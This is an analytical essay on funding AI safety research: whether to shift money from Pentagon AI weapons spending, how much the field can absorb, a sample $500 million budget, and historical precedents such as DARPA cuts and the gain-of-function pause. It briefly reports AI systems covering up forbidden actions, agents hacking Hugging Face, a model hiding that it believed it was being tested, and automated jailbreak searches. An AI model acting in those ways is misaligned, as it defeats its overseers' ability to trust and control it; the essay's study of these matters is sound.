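A more serious problem is that Lee compares total spending, but a legislator needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. In Jones's formula, the right amount to spend on a threat depends on how effective the spending is as well as on the size of the risk. Budgets should be proportional to risks only if spending is equally effective against both threats, which Lee assumes in a footnote. Someone who puts the AI risk at 2 per cent and the military risk at 8 per cent could defend the 8,000 to 1 spending ratio by arguing that a given percentage increase in spending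 is 2,000 times less effective against the AI risk than against the military risk.

That would be a very large difference, and Lee's conclusion survives a smaller one. In his example, a 10 per cent budget increase cuts military risk by 10 per cent, while the same percentage increase for safety cuts AI risk by only 0.1 per cent. Lee treats this as defeating his argument, but it doesn't, because the military increase costs $80 billion and the safety increase costs $10 million. If the military risk is 8 per cent and the AI risk is 2 per cent, the military money lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points and the safety money by 0.002, so safety does 20 times as much good per dollar. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that safety research could be much less responsive to money than defence and still be the better use of an extra dollar.

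People who commented on the letter disputed that more money would help. One wrote that "concrete plans translate into a budget" and that AI safety had no such plans. Another expected more spending to speed up AI instead of making it safer. Lee replied to the first that if an enemy built drone swarms that nobody knew how to stop, a country would pay people to look for an answer instead of cutting its defence budget. He argued that if there is a 50 per cent chance that safety money works as well as military money, it is worth at least half as much on average. That follows, but the 50 per cent is a guess. He replied to the second that an extra $1 billion each for safety and capabilities would multiply safety funding by five to ten but raise capabilities spending by half a per cent at most.

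Lee's comparison is also too broad to be much use in judging spending on AI weapons. The $800 billion military budget covers soldiers' wages, nuclear submarines and much else that Congress would keep if it cut drone contracts. Counting only the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in 2026 lowers the ratio from 8,000 to 134. The 8 per cent would also have to shrink to the part of the military threat that those systems address, which Lee does not estimate. Nor does Lee propose that the Pentagon fund AI safety.

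### A third of AI research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024) recommends that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This target doesn't depend on the size of the military budget. The paper's 25 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists who developed modern AI. Their main evidence that safety is neglected is an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of scientific publications on AI are about safety.

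They don't derive the one-third figure from a model. They describe it as comparable to what the same organisations spend on making AI more capable, and they admit that they "do not know if technical work can fundamentally solve these challenges in time". They argue that more money could still help because researchers have done little work on many of the problems, and that larger models won't solve them automatically. The proposal also covers work outside this report's definition of safety research, such as reducing bias and building the values of different populations into AI.

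The target would be hard to apply to the Pentagon because the amount depends on which spending counts as AI research. A third of the $2.2 billion it requested for AI research is about $730 million, while a third of the whole DAWG request, which the Pentagon also labels research and development, is $18.2 billion. An official could also avoid the target by relabeling spending on drones as purchases.

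Bengio and his co-authors have a reason to set a target instead of trusting companies to choose one. Safety research is largely a public good. A method that prevents an AI disaster protects people everywhere, including the customers of companies that paid nothing towards it, so each company has too little reason to pay. Jones described a related problem in his interview with Gilson. Each AI company reasons that its rivals will race ahead whatever it does, and that it may be safer than they are, so it keeps racing too. This is good evidence that companies left to themselves will spend too little on safety, but not of how much more they should spend.

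### Which budget should pay

The usual economic rule is to take money from wherever the last dollar does the least good. The calculations above don't show where that is, because they compare safety with consumption in general or with defence as a whole. The size of the increase is no reason to single out weapons either. Jones's 1 per cent of GDP is nearly six times DAWG's entire 2027 request, while the extra $80 million for CAISI is small enough to come from almost any federal department.

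In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies where extra resources for safety research should come from, though the resource is computing power instead of money. Gan models an AI company that gives 50 per cent of its computing power to making its AI more capable, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate programming and ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything. A regulator wants more computing power for safety, and can take it from customers or from capability research.

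If a company takes resources for safety research from serving customers, customers get less service now, but new capabilities arrive on time. If it takes those resources from capability research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have longer to prepare for each new capability, but people spend longer exposed to the risky models that already exist. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the company will no longer need for capability research once the final model is finished.

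Gan's main result is that the source whose use involves the smaller loss depends on how much of that computing power customers could use. If they could use more than 63.5 per cent of the company's total after the work is done, delay harms them a lot, and the computing power for the extra safety research should come from their share. If they could use less, some should also come from capability research. When it comes from customers' share and most of the safety work is done early, the chance of humans losing control of AI falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower.

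The answer depends on how much of its computing power the company already uses for capability research. If the share is above 64 per cent, cutting it loses so little time that the cut should be worthwhile however much computing power customers could use. According to Anthropic's financial filing, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan therefore concludes that capability research is the better source at Anthropic. But the 73 per cent includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the share for research could be below 64 per cent.

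Gan's risks are assumptions. The 75 per cent comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, in which the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, proposed ways to slow AI development. The group gave the figure "for the sake of example", along with a risk of 40 per cent under stricter regulation. Gan set the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The fall to 51 per cent depends on that choice, just as Jones's results depend on his. The 63.5 per cent threshold depends less on these assumptions. It is the same whether the starting risk is 75 or 25 per cent, but it falls to 38.2 per cent if safety research is a tenth as productive as Gan assumes.

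The model doesn't include weapons. To add them, Gan would need to know how much security a country loses for each dollar it takes from weapons, which would correspond to the services that customers lose in the model. The transfer would also work differently. A company can quickly move chips from customers to safety experiments, but a government that cancels a drone contract gets money, which someone still has to use to hire researchers and buy or rent chips.

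Other proposals also draw on the AI industry's resources. Jones suggests a tax on the chips that train and run AI models. The AI Futures Project would eventually make companies devote at least 70 per cent of their computing power to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety, leaving 5 per cent for capability research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes giving companies incentives to move resources from automated AI research to safety work or wider use of existing AI if that research crosses a danger threshold.

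These proposals would take resources from the work that creates the risk, so they could reduce that risk even if the safety research they fund achieves little. Taking money from AI weapons has that advantage only if military spending also speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities.

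## What more money for safety and security research could buy

Money for safety and security research only helps if people can do the work, whichever budget it comes from. Researchers need computers, access to advanced AI models and ideas worth testing, and a funder can't always buy these. The amount of extra money a field can use well is called its absorptive capacity. Private donors began to test this field's capacity in 2026 by giving far more than before.

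The largest private funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists 11 private funders, with combined giving of about $540 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of its figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Even so, a new public programme would join a field whose private funding is expected to roughly triple in a year. That weakens the claim that the field is short of money, at least for the kinds of work that donors like to fund.

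### How much the field can absorb

The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had raised the fund from £15 million to £27 million, so the average grant was about £450,000, or $600,000. The institute planned to take applications for another round that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

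Only one applicant in 13 got a grant, which shows high demand for money but not how many good projects went unfunded. The 41 proposals that reached the shortlist and missed out are better evidence of that. At the average grant, they would have cost about $25 million, a twentieth of $500 million. Funding all 800 proposals would have cost about $490 million, but most of that would have gone to proposals that reviewers turned down at the first stage, when they judged feasibility, relevance and the strength of the team. A bigger fund could usefully spend more than $25 million, because it would attract more applicants and might allow grants above the £1 million limit.

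A smaller British programme funded research on protecting services such as hospitals and financial markets from AI-related failures. It was about as selective, making 20 grants of up to £200,000 from over 300 applications, according to UK AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered $40 million for technical safety research, partly to find out how much demand there was. It covered 21 research areas, with grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and the funder was willing to spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Mendel's *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) reports that the funder's technical safety team gave over $140 million that year, up from $40 million in 2024. Mendel, a member of the team, thought that the impact of each dollar had stayed about the same while the team's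 staff and grants tripled. If he is right, the marginal value of safety money had not yet started to fall. But this is the grantmakers' own judgement, in a post meant to recruit colleagues, and nobody has measured the impact.

Coefficient's staff describe a different shortage, of people to find and assess projects. In May 2026 one of them wrote in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without the new grantmaker, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, from the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, also warns that much of the new money might take years to deploy, but Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so the two sources are not independent.

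A commenter who had chosen grants for another fund doubted this explanation and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The Coefficient grantmaker replied that some groups could do useful work with more money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient's standard, while others were waiting for someone to assess them.

A government would also need grantmakers. Coefficient expects to give about $1 billion with some 70 staff working on AI, or about $14 million per person. At that rate, a $500 million programme would need about 35 people, and Mendel wasn't sure his team could find the three or four grantmakers it wanted.

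The supply of researchers is growing. By one estimate, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Over the same period, the number of safety papers accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences rose from 48 to 744, according to a count that used a language model to classify titles and abstracts. About three-quarters of the safety papers accepted since 2019 had no visible link to a known safety organisation or funder. A funder could therefore support not only the full-time specialists but also academics who already do some safety work or might switch to it.

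The papers also suggest that grants are not always what limits research. A 2026 comparison of 79 grants with counts of papers found the biggest mismatch in interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. Researchers published about 37 times as many papers on it as its grants would predict. Only $1 million of the $764 million in grants was labeled for interpretability, while 657 papers on it appeared in 2025 alone. The $1 million surely understates spending on interpretability, because general grants to research groups also pay for it and AI companies fund their own teams, so the mismatch doesn't prove neglect. Interpretability grew quickly even though donors set aside little money specifically for it.

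### What limits each use of money

The field is short of experienced researchers. Training fellowships were expecting 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. These graduates need supervisors who can choose good problems and recognise a bad result, and a supervisor takes years to train. Money can attract senior people sooner, and Coefficient encourages the groups it funds to budget for higher salaries. But a researcher who leaves a company's safety team for a charity adds less to the field than one who comes from outside it. Coefficient is trying to bring in outsiders with an initial $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

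FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, raised more than $30 million in 2025 to grow from 15 researchers to over 30, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The money also pays for at least 20 fellows a year, more workshops and a new policy team. The total comes to about $1 million per researcher if the money lasts one year, or about $500,000 if it lasts two.

Computing power is easier to buy. The Alignment Project can add cloud computing to its grants so that academics can run experiments their universities couldn't afford. But more computing power doesn't let outsiders run the most advanced closed models themselves, because the companies keep the weights private. Researchers need those weights to study a model's internals, so outsiders mostly use open models, which may not behave like the most advanced closed ones.

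Independent testing also depends on access to models. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and what it calls "priority access to top models". A new testing company without such access can only question the public version. Questioning a model is also becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Testers will increasingly need to see a model's internal activity, and only its developer can allow that. More money would pay for testers, but a government might have to secure their access by law or agreement.

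The main limit on protecting model weights is what companies are willing to do. RAND's researchers have already described the defences a laboratory would need. Public money can pay for better defences and for outsiders to try to break them, but it can't make a company install those defences or accept the delays they cause its researchers. Security specialists are also scarce, and AI companies compete for them. Nearly half of those companies' vacancies on one job board for the field were for people with security skills.

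Repairing software flaws depends on the people who maintain the software, many of whom are volunteers. AI has made finding flaws much faster, and Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists a service that searches open-source programs for flaws if their maintainers opt in. But someone still has to confirm each flaw and write a repair that doesn't break anything else. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public record and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The record may miss some repairs, but the gap is so large that paying for more searches would mainly add to the backlog. Funders would reduce that backlog by paying maintainers to confirm and repair the flaws already reported.

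Another approach is to prevent the flaws through formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires. According to Mendel, a researcher named Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. Mendel encouraged Gross to aim higher and, after several conversations, gave him and a colleague $1 million to start something in this field. They founded a company, Theorem, and told Mendel that they probably would not have set such a large goal without the grant.

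### AI agents as safety researchers

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could ease the shortage of people. A funder can buy more of their work by paying for computing power.

Anthropic has tried to automate the search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. It already paid outsiders to find them through a "bug bounty" with hundreds of participants. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks as well as all the participants combined. The jailbreaks had to get past the filters that stop its models from helping to make chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. Anthropic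 set the test and judged the result itself, but this kind of work would otherwise take many specialists.

Agents can also investigate other models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, then had them find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than the comparison methods and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

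In both cases someone could check the answer. A jailbreak either works or doesn't, and the researchers knew what they had planted in the misbehaving model. No one has a known answer to check against for a new model that may be hiding something its makers didn't intend. If an agent reports that such a model is safe, an experienced person has to decide whether to believe it, and the field is short of experienced people. The agents may also be untrustworthy. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

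For now, AI agents are best suited to work that is slow to do but quick to check, such as searching for jailbreaks, building tests and drafting software fixes. Using agents for this work lets the field put more money to use, though AI companies benefit first because they can use their strongest models before anyone else.

### How $500 million a year might be spent

One per cent of the Pentagon's 2027 request for DAWG is $546 million. This is rounded down to $500 million in the example below, which is half of the $1 billion that the House spending bill would give the office.

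Recent grants show what some of this research costs. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies support, gave 11 projects a total of more than $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

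| Use | Yearly sum | What it could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Large research groups | $140 million | Four groups at Redwood's $35 million a year |
| University projects | $60 million | 100 projects at the Alignment Project's average grant |
| Computing power | $60 million | Processors for outside researchers to share (assumed sum) |
| Testing of models | $105 million | $80 million to raise CAISI's budget from the proposed $20 million to $100 million, and $25 million for a group about the size of Epoch AI |
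| Protection of model weights | $45 million | 100 projects at the AI Safety Fund's average grant |
| Repair of software flaws | $50 million | 250 maintainers at an assumed $200,000 each |
| Research by AI agents | $40 million | Computing power, and staff to check the results (assumed sum) |

The total is 50 times CAISI's ceiling for 2026 and more than five times UK AISI's yearly budget, but only half of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. It equals a little over a quarter of what the 11 private funders give combined.

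The first two lines would be the hardest to spend well. At $1 million per researcher, $200 million would pay for about 200 people, a third of the technical workforce in 2025. A hundred university projects is more than twice the number that the Alignment Project shortlisted and then turned down. Donors already fund this kind of work, too. If Coefficient would have funded the same four research groups anyway, the government's $140 million would mostly let Coefficient fund its next choices, which it considers less valuable.

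The case for public funding is stronger for testing and software repair. A government can negotiate access to models that companies would refuse to give a charity, and it can test for dangers that involve state secrets. The results of repair spending could also be measured. If each of the 250 maintainers dealt with 20 flaws a year, they would clear the 4,866 on Anthropic's list within a year.

With ten times the money, $5 billion a year, the same split would no longer make sense. It would fund 40 groups the size of Redwood and 1,000 university projects, but the Alignment Project received fewer than 1,000 applications worldwide. CAISI's budget would rise to $820 million. UK AISI employs just over 100 technical staff on roughly $90 million, so CAISI would need more than 900 to spend its budget at a similar rate. Also, only a few companies make the models that most need testing, and a larger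 testing budget would not change that.

Computing power, agents and software repair could absorb much more money, because processors are for sale and there is a lot of old software to fix. A sensible $5 billion programme would therefore be mostly engineering, and would grow over several years while research groups trained supervisors. It would cost five times what the House bill gives DAWG, so some of the money would have to come from other parts of the budget.

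Jones values a life at $10 million. At that value, spending $500 million is worth the cost if it lowers the chance that all Americans die by at least about one in seven million. Spending $5 billion would have to lower it by about one in 700,000. The larger programme could fail that test even if the smaller one passes, because the extra money might go to weaker projects or to higher salaries for the same researchers.

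### What the research has delivered

One of the clearer recent results is the translation tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave to their agents. It uses two copies of a model. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model into text, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the text has to carry information about what is happening inside the model. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in the test than in use. The training doesn't directly reward accurate explanations, however, so the researchers used other methods to confirm what they found.

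Anthropic did that work itself, so it is evidence that safety research can succeed but not that it needs grants. Some grant-funded groups have results too. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Apollo Research, another group that Coefficient funds, worked with OpenAI in 2025 on training that made models about 30 times less likely to take hidden, forbidden actions in tests, though it did not eliminate them. These results make it plausible that more research would reduce the risk, but they don't show by how much.

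Well-funded research can also fall short of its aims. For years Anthropic's interpretability team tried to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now gave more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic was already using such tools to help monitor its models, though the team didn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

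These decisions could mean that the field lacks ideas, because neither of the two company teams that moved away from the goal of full understanding was short of money by the standards of a charity or a university. But another reason Lindsey gives is that Anthropic urgently needs its interpretability researchers to investigate real misbehaviour by its models. If urgent work is pushing out long-term research, a public funder could pay for the research that the companies have put aside.

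At least one specialist, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks full understanding is closer than these teams believed. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* returns to an image-recognition model that had persuaded many researchers that networks store unrelated ideas in the same neurons. He argues that ordinary design faults and weak tools made the model's last layer look incoherent. In a version with later design improvements, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons. He calls this a working hypothesis. Testing it would be cheap compared with any line of the $500 million portfolio, and if it is right, long-term interpretability research could put much more money to use than it gets now.

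### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Critics object that some safety funding speeds up the technology it is supposed to make safe. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Another is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which one commenter on the grantmaker's post called "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

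Current grants show the same overlap. The Alignment Project is funding Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford to study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model trained with today's optimisers will reach. Their method should make the outcome more predictable, and they hope to use it to steer models away from misaligned solutions. They will also test whether a related change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, which every AI developer would want, including those that do little about safety.

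One reply, which Lee also makes, is that grants are too small to matter compared with what companies spend on capabilities. That is true of typical projects. But a single method can have an effect far out of proportion to its cost, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, so comparing budgets doesn't remove the concern.

Another reply is that funders can choose work that adds little to what AI can do, such as testing models, protecting their weights and repairing software, which make up $200 million of the $500 million portfolio. But developers can still use test results to improve their models, and attackers can use the same tools as maintainers to find flaws in software.

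Some overlap is also unavoidable, and refusing to fund any method that makes AI more useful would exclude much of the research on keeping it under control. The downside of funding such a method depends on how soon a company would have developed it anyway. If a company would have done so within months, the grant hardly speeds up AI development, but it also adds little safety beyond what the company would have funded itself.

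Public money therefore does the most good on work that companies have little commercial reason to fund. In the Stanford project, that would mean paying for the attempt to steer models away from misaligned solutions and leaving the tests of faster training to industry.

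## Whether funding priorities change the pace of dangerous capabilities

Cutting spending on AI weapons would slow dangerous capabilities only if public money affects how fast a technology develops and those capabilities depend on the money the government would move. There is fairly good evidence that public money affects the pace of development, at least where the government is a main customer. Some weapons technology depends on military budgets, but the general AI models that can find software flaws or help with AI research mostly don't.

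### Defence research and private research

When a government cuts its research spending, companies might replace the lost money or cut back too. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) tests which is more common, using data on industries in OECD countries and individual French companies. Simply comparing government and company spending would be misleading, because governments may favour already growing industries, where companies would have spent more on research anyway.

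Moretti and his colleagues got around this by using defence budgets, which rise and fall largely for military and political reasons. Aerospace receives a large share of defence research money, for example, while food processing gets almost none. When a country's defence research budget grows, its past spending predicts how much extra each industry will receive. The economists used these predictions to isolate changes in public funding that had little to do with an industry's own prospects, then looked at how private research changed.

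A 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by roughly 5 per cent. Companies in the same industry in other countries also spent more. If cuts work the same way, taking money out of weapons research would make companies spend less on it too, which supports premise 3.

But this is an average over industries in which governments often pay for a large part of the research, so it can't simply be applied to AI. A 10 per cent cut to the Pentagon's $2.2 billion request for AI research would be $220 million. If companies spent $100 billion a year on AI research and cut it by 5 per cent in response, they would withdraw $5 billion, or about $23 for every dollar the Pentagon cut. That is hard to believe when most of their customers are civilians. Moretti and his colleagues also measured spending and productivity, which are poor guides to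 when a particular capability will arrive.

Public money can also advance something other than its target. *The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2024), a lecture on research funding, describes a study of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The grants led companies to file more patents, but about half of these were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

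The NIH, the world's largest funder of biomedical research, lets most applicants choose their own topics. It also runs competitions on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children, with about $2 million to $3 million set aside for each. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to make scientists change direction. He knew how much money each competition offered, how close its topic was to each scientist's earlier work, and who applied, so he could infer how much extra money would make up for a bigger change of subject.

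Scientists cared much more about the topic than about the money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to the topic had about 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile. The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that getting scientists to change direction slightly would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

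In an online appendix, Myers illustrates how small that change is with the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. A very similar next project would be testing a dengue vaccine on monkeys. A more typical one would be a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV. The virologist would want about four times the expected grant money to choose the more typical project over the dengue vaccine. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers 2019) estimated that a larger change, of about 30 per cent, would cost roughly $4 million, more than the NIH gives under any of its common types of grant.

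These prices depend on a model of how scientists weigh money against effort. Myers also tested cause and effect more directly by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their work was closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

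Funding can therefore steer research, but slowly and expensively, and the change may not last. A funding cut may not work quickly either, because researchers who are attached to their subject have a strong reason to look for another funder before changing subjects.

### When the money stopped

DARPA, then called ARPA, was the dominant funder of early American AI research. From 1962 it paid for much of the work at MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon University. It gave laboratories large grants and let researchers choose many of their own problems. MIT's Project MAC, which worked on AI and ways of sharing computers, started in 1963 with about $2 million.

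DARPA became less generous after 1969, when the Mansfield Amendment barred the Pentagon from funding research with no direct or apparent relationship to a military function. Congress loosened the rule a year later, but the agency kept asking for practical results. In 1971 it started a five-year programme on understanding speech, which cost about $15 million. A Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy met the target in 1976 by recognising sentences made from about 1,000 words, but speakers had to keep to a rigid grammar. DARPA didn't fund the follow-up the researchers had hoped for.

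Military money returned in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA spent about $1 billion over ten years. The programme paid for faster computers and for AI meant to drive a vehicle, assist a fighter pilot and help the Navy manage battles. In 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office, Jacob Schwartz, decided that the AI work was not delivering enough and cut it sharply. The commercial market for specialised AI computers collapsed the same year, because cheaper ordinary machines could do the same job.

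These downturns became known as AI winters. Companies closed, and some researchers stopped calling their work AI. But some of the research continued with private money. IBM and Bell Labs kept working on statistical methods for speech recognition, which had become the leading approach by the time DARPA returned to the subject in the 1980s. In 1989 researchers at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. Software that recognises vehicles in drone footage often uses a descendant of that design.

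It is hard to say how much the cuts themselves slowed AI. DARPA cut funding partly because the research had disappointed, and computers were too slow for the methods that later succeeded, so progress might have been slow on any budget. The Mansfield Amendment is the best evidence of the cuts' own effect, because its supporters were worried about the military's influence on science during the Vietnam War, not the quality of AI research. But it came so soon before the disappointments of the 1970s that nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The history does show that a military funder could build a research field and later damage it when the field had few other funders. It also shows that researchers could continue where a company had a civilian use for their work.

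The US funding pause on certain virus experiments is closer to the proposal to move money out of AI weapons, because the government withheld money specifically to stop research it considered dangerous. Gain-of-function research, in the broad sense, gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed experiments make a virus deadlier or more contagious to learn how a pandemic might start. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) announced a halt to new federal money for projects that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more likely to spread between them through the air. The announcement came in October 2014, after a series of accidents at government laboratories.

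Gain-of-function research was unusually easy to control through funding. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) cites an estimate by the virologist Michael Imperiale that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest work, a handful of them in the United States. The NIH had historically funded the American ones. Even so, the funding pause stopped only part of the research. HHS, the federal health department, reported that the NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected. Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, later put the number at 21, of which 10 received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. The rules allowed exceptions for work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security" (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies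 for Research Using Pathogens*).

Some researchers used the pause to prepare. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin, which had done some of the bird flu experiments that started the controversy, spent part of it looking for genetic changes that help bird flu viruses multiply in mammalian cells, without using live virus. When the pause ended, Kawaoka told CIDRAP that his team would now propose testing how those changes affect virus replication (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). The pause had moved the group to safer work for a time, but that work also made the riskier experiments easier to plan.

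The pause ended in December 2017, when NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced it with a review of individual projects. Epstein found that only four proposals had gone through this review in about seven years. Officials approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. That could mean few scientists still wanted to do such work, or that the review missed most of it. In a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic viruses. Some of them may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution, but Epstein considers the gap between the survey results and the number of reviews troubling.

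The pause also discouraged research that it wasn't meant to stop. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Undark that all his laboratory work on seasonal flu was put on hold, although he wasn't proposing to make a new virus. Seema Lakdawala, who had cut back her work with dangerous pathogens, said that biosafety officers brought the police to her laboratory to confiscate weakened flu viruses, and that the FBI then called her. She said her field had become more averse to risk. A broad cut to military AI could similarly discourage research on navigation or on making image recognition more reliable.

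Nobody has measured whether the pause reduced the total amount of dangerous virus research. It didn't cover privately funded work, and other countries didn't have to follow it. Georgetown University's research centre CSET found about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 on experiments that add to or remove a pathogen's abilities. Around half had no author with an American affiliation. Most of the 7,000 papers were probably not about the riskiest experiments, and the count doesn't show how much research there would have been without the pause. The pause is good evidence that withdrawing public money can delay particular projects, but not that it keeps a capability from being developed.

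### Who pays for general AI models

Two of the most worrying AI capabilities are finding software flaws that attackers can exploit and doing AI research with little human help. Both come from models that companies train for many kinds of work. A model that writes and corrects programs well is also likely to be good at finding such flaws, and software companies will pay for it whether or not armies do.

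The Pentagon provides a small share of the money behind these models. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a thesis by an American military lawyer, contrasts AI with earlier military technologies that depended on federal funding. Commercial companies pay for most AI development and aim it at civilian uses. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 that mention AI in their descriptions. The government had committed $7.2 billion to these contracts, which could eventually be worth $91.8 billion. The Pentagon accounts for 98.9 per cent of that potential value.

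In mid-2025 the Pentagon also gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts of up to $200 million each to adapt their most advanced models for national security. That year OpenAI alone raised $40 billion from investors.

| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Projected AI spending worldwide | $2.52 trillion | 2026 |
| Potential value of federal AI contracts | $91.8 billion | Life of the contracts |
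| OpenAI's funding round | $40 billion | 2025 |
| Money committed to federal AI contracts | $7.2 billion | September 2023 to March 2026 |
| Pentagon contracts with the four model companies | Up to $800 million | Awarded in 2025 |

The $7.2 billion comes to about $2.9 billion a year over two and a half years, or roughly a tenth of 1 per cent of projected worldwide AI spending for 2026. The comparison is rough because the worldwide figure includes equipment and services for businesses that use AI, as well as the cost of developing it, and the federal figure leaves out contracts that don't mention AI in their descriptions. But even if the true federal share were ten times larger, it would be only about 1 per cent.

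A dispute in 2026 gives more direct evidence of how much an AI company depends on the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let its tools be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the defence secretary labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. According to Denford and colleagues, this effectively ended Anthropic's work with the federal government, although the National Security Agency reportedly uses its Claude Mythos model. Losing military business didn't stop Anthropic from building more capable models, though one case can't show that the dispute had no effect.

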